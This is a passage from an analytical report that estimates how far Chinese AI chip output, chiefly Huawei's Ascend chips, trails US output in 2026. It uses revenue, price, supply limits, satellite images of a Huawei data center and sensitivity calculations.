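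A total of this kind is the one to use for estimating what Chinese AI companies can do today. Domestic output is the better guide to what they could add if the United States cut off imports and rentals.

### A check against one data center

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on revenue or leaked production plans. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power capacity from the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs. One of the campus's three zones had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers, so they excluded it. The remaining four buildings could support an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

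The images showed blurred, colored traces of moving fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, which suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Cottier and Bye estimate that these three hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is equivalent to about 32,000 B300s by FP8 performance, or 22,000 by TPP.

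They put the Horinger site at about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest. Another page from Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger's share 5.5%. The two figures probably describe different stages of construction. That page gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,246 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946. The computing power per megawatt is nearly the same either way.

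Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's working capacity at 170 megawatts, about 18% of the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. The American site gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt.

Horinger is about as large as the world's biggest AI data center was in August 2024, when a Google site held the record with roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The record has since doubled about every seven months. Horinger should reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents when its fourth building opens around the end of 2026. A fifth, designed for Ascend 950s, would bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

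The study is only a partial check on national output. Its power estimate is independent of Huawei's sales, but Cottier and Bye used sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings. The site would have used about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March, so the sales estimates are physically plausible.

The 14-fold gap between the two sites is close to the lower estimate of the gap in national stock, but that may be chance, because a country can spread its chips over many sites or concentrate them in a few. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centers that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

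## How much each assumption changes the gap

To see how far an error in one input moves the final comparison, an analyst can write the gap as a single formula:

gap = US output ÷ (N ÷ k), where N is the smaller of (S ÷ p) and Q

N is the number of Chinese chips. The public evidence on spending, price and the supply ceiling is best for Huawei, so a national comparison also multiplies Chinese output by a factor m to include other Chinese designers.

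As long as customers buy fewer chips than Huawei can make, the effects are proportional. Doubling spending halves the gap, and doubling the average price or k doubles it. Once they are buying every chip it can make, extra spending raises the price without changing the gap, which then depends only on Q, k, m and US output.

### A base case for 2026

| Input | Base value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending (S) | $12 billion | Huawei's revenue forecast |
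| Average price (p) | $10,000 | spring prices for Huawei's mix of chips |
| Supply ceiling (Q) | 1.5 million chips | Epoch AI's production estimate |
| Performance ratio (k) | 6.5 | TPP, averaged over Epoch AI's mix of chips |
| Factor for other Chinese designers (m) | 1.5 | Bernstein's estimate for 2025 |
| US output | 11 million B300-equivalents | between 9.2 million (Nvidia and Google only) and 12.1 million (if Nvidia makes 63% of the total) |

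With these values, the gap is about 40:

- $12 billion ÷ $10,000 = 1.2 million chips
- 1.2 million ÷ 6.5 × 1.5 = about 277,000 B300-equivalents
- 11 million ÷ 277,000 = about 40

Spending could exceed $12 billion, because Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) describes the increase to that figure as a minimum. At $10,000 a chip, spending of $15 billion would reach the ceiling.

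### One input at a time

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their base values. It ranks the inputs by the ratio of the highest gap to the lowest.

| Input | Range | Gap | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance ratio (k) | 3 to 10 | 18 to 61 | 3.3 |
| Average price | $8,000 to $20,000 | 32 to 79 | 2.5 |
| Spending | $19 billion to $7.5 billion | 32 to 64 | 2.0 |
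| Estimate of US output | 6.89 million to 12.1 million | 25 to 44 | 1.8 |
| Factor for other Chinese designers | 2.0 to 1.25 | 30 to 48 | 1.6 |
| Definition of US output | Nvidia only to all US designers | 27 to 40 | 1.4 |
| Supply ceiling | 2 million to 1 million chips | 40 to 48 | 1.2 |

The range for k runs from Cunningham's most favorable estimate for inference to his least favorable one for training. The spending range runs from Huawei's 2025 revenue to the annual rate implied by Futurum's estimate for a single quarter. The ceiling ranges from roughly what Huawei could build with Chinese-made memory (240,000 950DTs plus up to 750,000 950PRs, based on Epoch AI's figures) to the Council on Foreign Relations' high case.

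Price and spending rank high because they vary separately in the table. They affect the gap only through S ÷ p, the number of chips, which can be checked against IDC's shipment counts. Those counts make an average price of $20,000 very unlikely. If Huawei ships between 1.14 million and 1.5 million chips, the gap is 32 to 42, regardless of price and revenue. k is then by far the largest uncertainty.

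The ceiling comes last only because base-case sales are below it. It matters much more when the spending figure is too high. If an analyst mistook China's $81 billion of total AI investment in 2025 for Huawei's chip revenue, the formula would give 8.1 million chips and a gap of about 6 without the ceiling, but 1.5 million chips and a gap of 32 with it.

Huawei's actual sales are probably close to the ceiling. According to Tom's Hardware, even the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned to make would probably not meet demand. The ceiling may also rise during the year. The Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the first. However, extra dies raise Q only if Huawei can find memory for them.

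The definition of US output has a modest effect on the gap, and part of that effect comes from comparing Nvidia alone with all Chinese designers. That mismatched comparison gives a gap of 27, while comparing Nvidia with Huawei gives 41.

### Inputs that move together

Some combinations of these values describe chips that don't exist. Cheaper Ascends are usually weaker, so an analyst who changes the price often has to change k too. The next table multiplies price by k to get the cost of one B300-equivalent, using Chan and colleagues' spring prices for the 950PR and 910C and Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT.

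| Chip | Price | k in TPP | Cost per B300-equivalent in TPP | k in memory bandwidth | Cost per B300-equivalent in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | $8,600 | 7.5 | $64,500 | 5 | $43,000 |
| Ascend 910C | $10,000 | 5 | $50,000 | 2.5 | $25,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 7.5 | $150,000 | 2 | $40,000 |

Combining the 950PR's price with the 950DT's bandwidth ratio would give a cost of $17,200, less than half the correct figure for either chip.

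Both the price and k can also be worse than the headline figures. Tom's Hardware cites a price of 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the Atlas 350, the 950PR card, which has a k of about 8.7 in FP4. At that price and k, one B300-equivalent costs about $138,000, compared with $58,000 at the spring price and the advertised speed of 2 PFLOPS. The $16,000 may be a retail price, since Reuters found that the 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year.

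Spending affects price as well, as in the 20% rise that The Information linked to bulk orders for the 950PR. Suppose spending on Ascends rose by half, from $12 billion to $18 billion:

- With the price fixed at $10,000 and no ceiling, Huawei would sell 1.8 million chips and the gap would fall from 40 to 26.
- If the average price rose by 30%, Huawei would sell 1.38 million chips and the gap would fall only to 34.

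A large buyer can also get more chips without an increase in national output. Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself. The diverted chips raised ByteDance's spending without adding to the national total.

Huawei's ceiling and the factor for other designers are linked because the companies compete for the same memory. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that CXMT has started making HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM, on a small scale and that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing it. If those companies buy memory that Huawei would otherwise use, m goes up and Huawei's Q goes down. Raising m without lowering Q would count some of that memory twice.

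Measuring both countries' chips in FP8 instead of TPP reduces the gap from 40 to about 31. The average k for Huawei's chips falls from 6.5 to about 4.3, with the 910C measured in FP16. Changing the measure only for China would understate the gap, at 26, because US output is also higher in FP8, at about 13 million B300-equivalents. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUs compare better with the B300 in FP8 than in TPP.

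Measuring output by memory bandwidth instead of TPP makes a bigger difference. With Epoch AI's mix of chips, about 3.1 Ascends match the bandwidth of one B300. Nvidia's B300s and Rubins together have the bandwidth of about 8.2 million B300s. That is about 21 times Huawei's total, roughly half the 41-fold gap in TPP.

Descriptions of a chip's speed can also mislead when they compare chips at different precisions. In March, people familiar with the 950PR told Reuters that it offered a small improvement in raw computing power over the 910C. That is true if the 950PR runs in FP8 and the 910C in FP16, but in TPP the 950PR is a third weaker. An analyst who therefore gave the 950PR the 910C's k of 5 would overstate the 950PR's output in TPP by half.

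### Three combined cases

The next table changes several inputs at once, using values that can plausibly occur together. All three cases assume that Huawei earns $12 billion.

| | Low gap | Middle | High gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.14 million |
| Average price | $8,000 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| Performance ratio (k) | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Factor for other Chinese designers | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
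| Chinese output, B300-equivalents | 600,000 | 277,000 | 158,000 |
| US output, B300-equivalents | 9.2 million | 11 million | 12.1 million |
| Gap | 15 | 40 | 76 |

Chinese output differs by a factor of 3.8 between the low and high cases, and US output by a factor of only 1.3.

The low case assumes that Chinese companies use their chips almost entirely for inference, and the high case assumes they use them for training. The low case is more realistic in this respect, because leading Chinese developers still appear to prefer Nvidia chips for training. Both cases use estimates of delivered performance for k, so they also assume that other American chips get as close to their advertised speeds as the B300 does.

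A published estimate falls between the middle and high cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that US companies would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

The figure for 2025 has held up fairly well. The higher estimate of Nvidia's 2025 output is 2.7 million B300-equivalents. Dividing that by Nvidia's 63% share of US output gives a US total of 4.3 million, about 20 times the 220,000 estimated for all Chinese designers.

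The 50-fold figure for 2026 now looks too high. If Chinese output is 277,000 B300-equivalents, US designers would have to produce almost 14 million for the gap to be that large. Forecasts available in late 2025 made a 50-fold gap look more likely. Using only SemiAnalysis's low forecast for Huawei, with the same factor of 1.5 for other designers, would have given a 74-fold gap.

### Combining the uncertainties

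Taking the most extreme value in every row of the sensitivity table would give a gap between about 3 and 260. The upper end can't be right, because it combines $7.5 billion in revenue with a price of $20,000 per chip. Huawei would then sell 375,000 chips in the whole year, far fewer than it shipped in the first six months.

Even when the values don't contradict each other, multiplying the worst cases together exaggerates the range. If each of four independent inputs has a 5% chance of being at or beyond its unfavorable end, there is only about a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are.

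A better method uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For each input, the analyst divides the highest value by the lowest and takes the square root. This gives the factor by which the input could be off in either direction from the middle of its range on a log scale. If the factors are independent, the analyst then squares their natural logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the logarithm of the combined factor.

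The next table does this for the low and high cases. It uses the number of chips instead of spending and price because errors in those two inputs are linked.

| Input | Range | Factor in each direction | Logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 1.14 million to 1.5 million | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Performance ratio (k) | 4 to 9 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.164 |
| Factor for other Chinese designers | 1.25 to 1.6 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
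| US output | 9.2 million to 12.1 million | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | | 0.217 |

The square root of 0.217 is about 0.47, which converts back to a factor of 1.6. Multiplying the four factors directly would give 2.2.

The midpoint of the low and high cases on this scale is the square root of 15 × 76, or about 34. Dividing and multiplying 34 by 1.6 gives a range of about 21 to 55, much narrower than 15 to 76. This is roughly a 90% interval for the gap if the four input ranges are 90% intervals and their errors are independent. The result is only approximate because the input ranges are judgments based on a handful of sources.

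The performance ratio accounts for about three-quarters of the total in the last column. If k were known exactly, the combined factor would fall from 1.6 to about 1.26, and a gap centered on 34 would range from 27 to 43. Much of the spread in k comes from the difference between inference and training, so an analyst interested in only one of them can narrow the range without new data.

### The cost of parity

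The same formula can be reversed to show how much China would have to spend to match American output. Adamson and colleagues projected that US designers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. The table multiplies both that projection and the newer estimate of 11 million by three costs per B300-equivalent.

| Cost per B300-equivalent | To match 6.89 million | To match 11 million |
|---|---|---|
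| $54,000 (average price of $8,000) | $370 billion | $590 billion |
| $135,000 (950DT at $20,000) | $930 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $251,000 (950DT at September's quotes) | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

At $40,000 each, 6.89 million B300s would cost about $276 billion. The $930 billion figure is 3.4 times that, and this ratio is the 950DT's price-performance disadvantage (r) in FP4.

Both the $370 billion and $930 billion figures are hypothetical because there aren't enough chips to buy. At a k of 6.75, matching 6.89 million B300s would take about 46 million Ascend 950s, or 31 times Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei can make in 2026. If buyers spent $930 billion at Huawei, they would get the same 1.5 million chips at an average price of about $620,000, and the gap would stay at 32 with the other assumptions at their base values.

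Memory would be the biggest obstacle. If all 46 million chips were 950DTs, they would need about 186 million HBM stacks, roughly 85 times the 2.2 million that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. Making 950PRs instead, which use slower memory, would avoid the HBM shortage but would still require about 155,000 logic wafers a month at a 35% yield. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month on its 7- and 5-nanometer processes after a two-year expansion, and some of those wafers have to go to phones and other products.

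### What would bring the gap below tenfold

With US output at 11 million B300-equivalents, Chinese designers would have to produce more than 1.1 million, four times the base case, to bring the gap below tenfold.

Changing one assumption is not enough. The low case already favors China on every input and still gives a gap of 15. Replacing its US figure with the old projection of 6.89 million would reduce the gap only to between 11 and 12. If the US figure stayed the same, one change would be enough only if Huawei produced 2.3 million chips or k were about 2.6, which is below Cunningham's range for inference.

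The gap would fall to about 9 if four things were true at once:

- Huawei produces the full 1.5 million chips.
- Only three Ascends are needed to match a B300, the most favorable estimate for inference.
- The other Chinese designers together produce as much computing power as Huawei.
- US output is only 9.2 million B300-equivalents, which leaves nothing for Amazon, AMD or other US designers besides Nvidia and Google.

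The third and fourth conditions are especially unlikely, because the other Chinese companies' chips are probably weaker on average than Huawei's, and Amazon and AMD both supply AI chips.

For Chinese output to reach parity, all four conditions would have to hold and Huawei would have to make about 14 million chips, nine times the ceiling. No plausible error in price, revenue or k could make up that difference. IDC's count for the first half of the year would have to be wrong by a similar factor, or Huawei would have to ship more than 13 million chips in the second half.

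Published scenarios with a gap below tenfold in 2026 add large numbers of American chips to China's own output. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted exports of H200s would reduce the US advantage in newly obtained computing power to less than sevenfold. In the most extreme scenario Adamson and colleagues considered, China would obtain 1.1 times as much new computing power as the US. That would require US chipmakers to get 45% of their AI chip revenue from China and to have no spare capacity to replace the chips they sold there.
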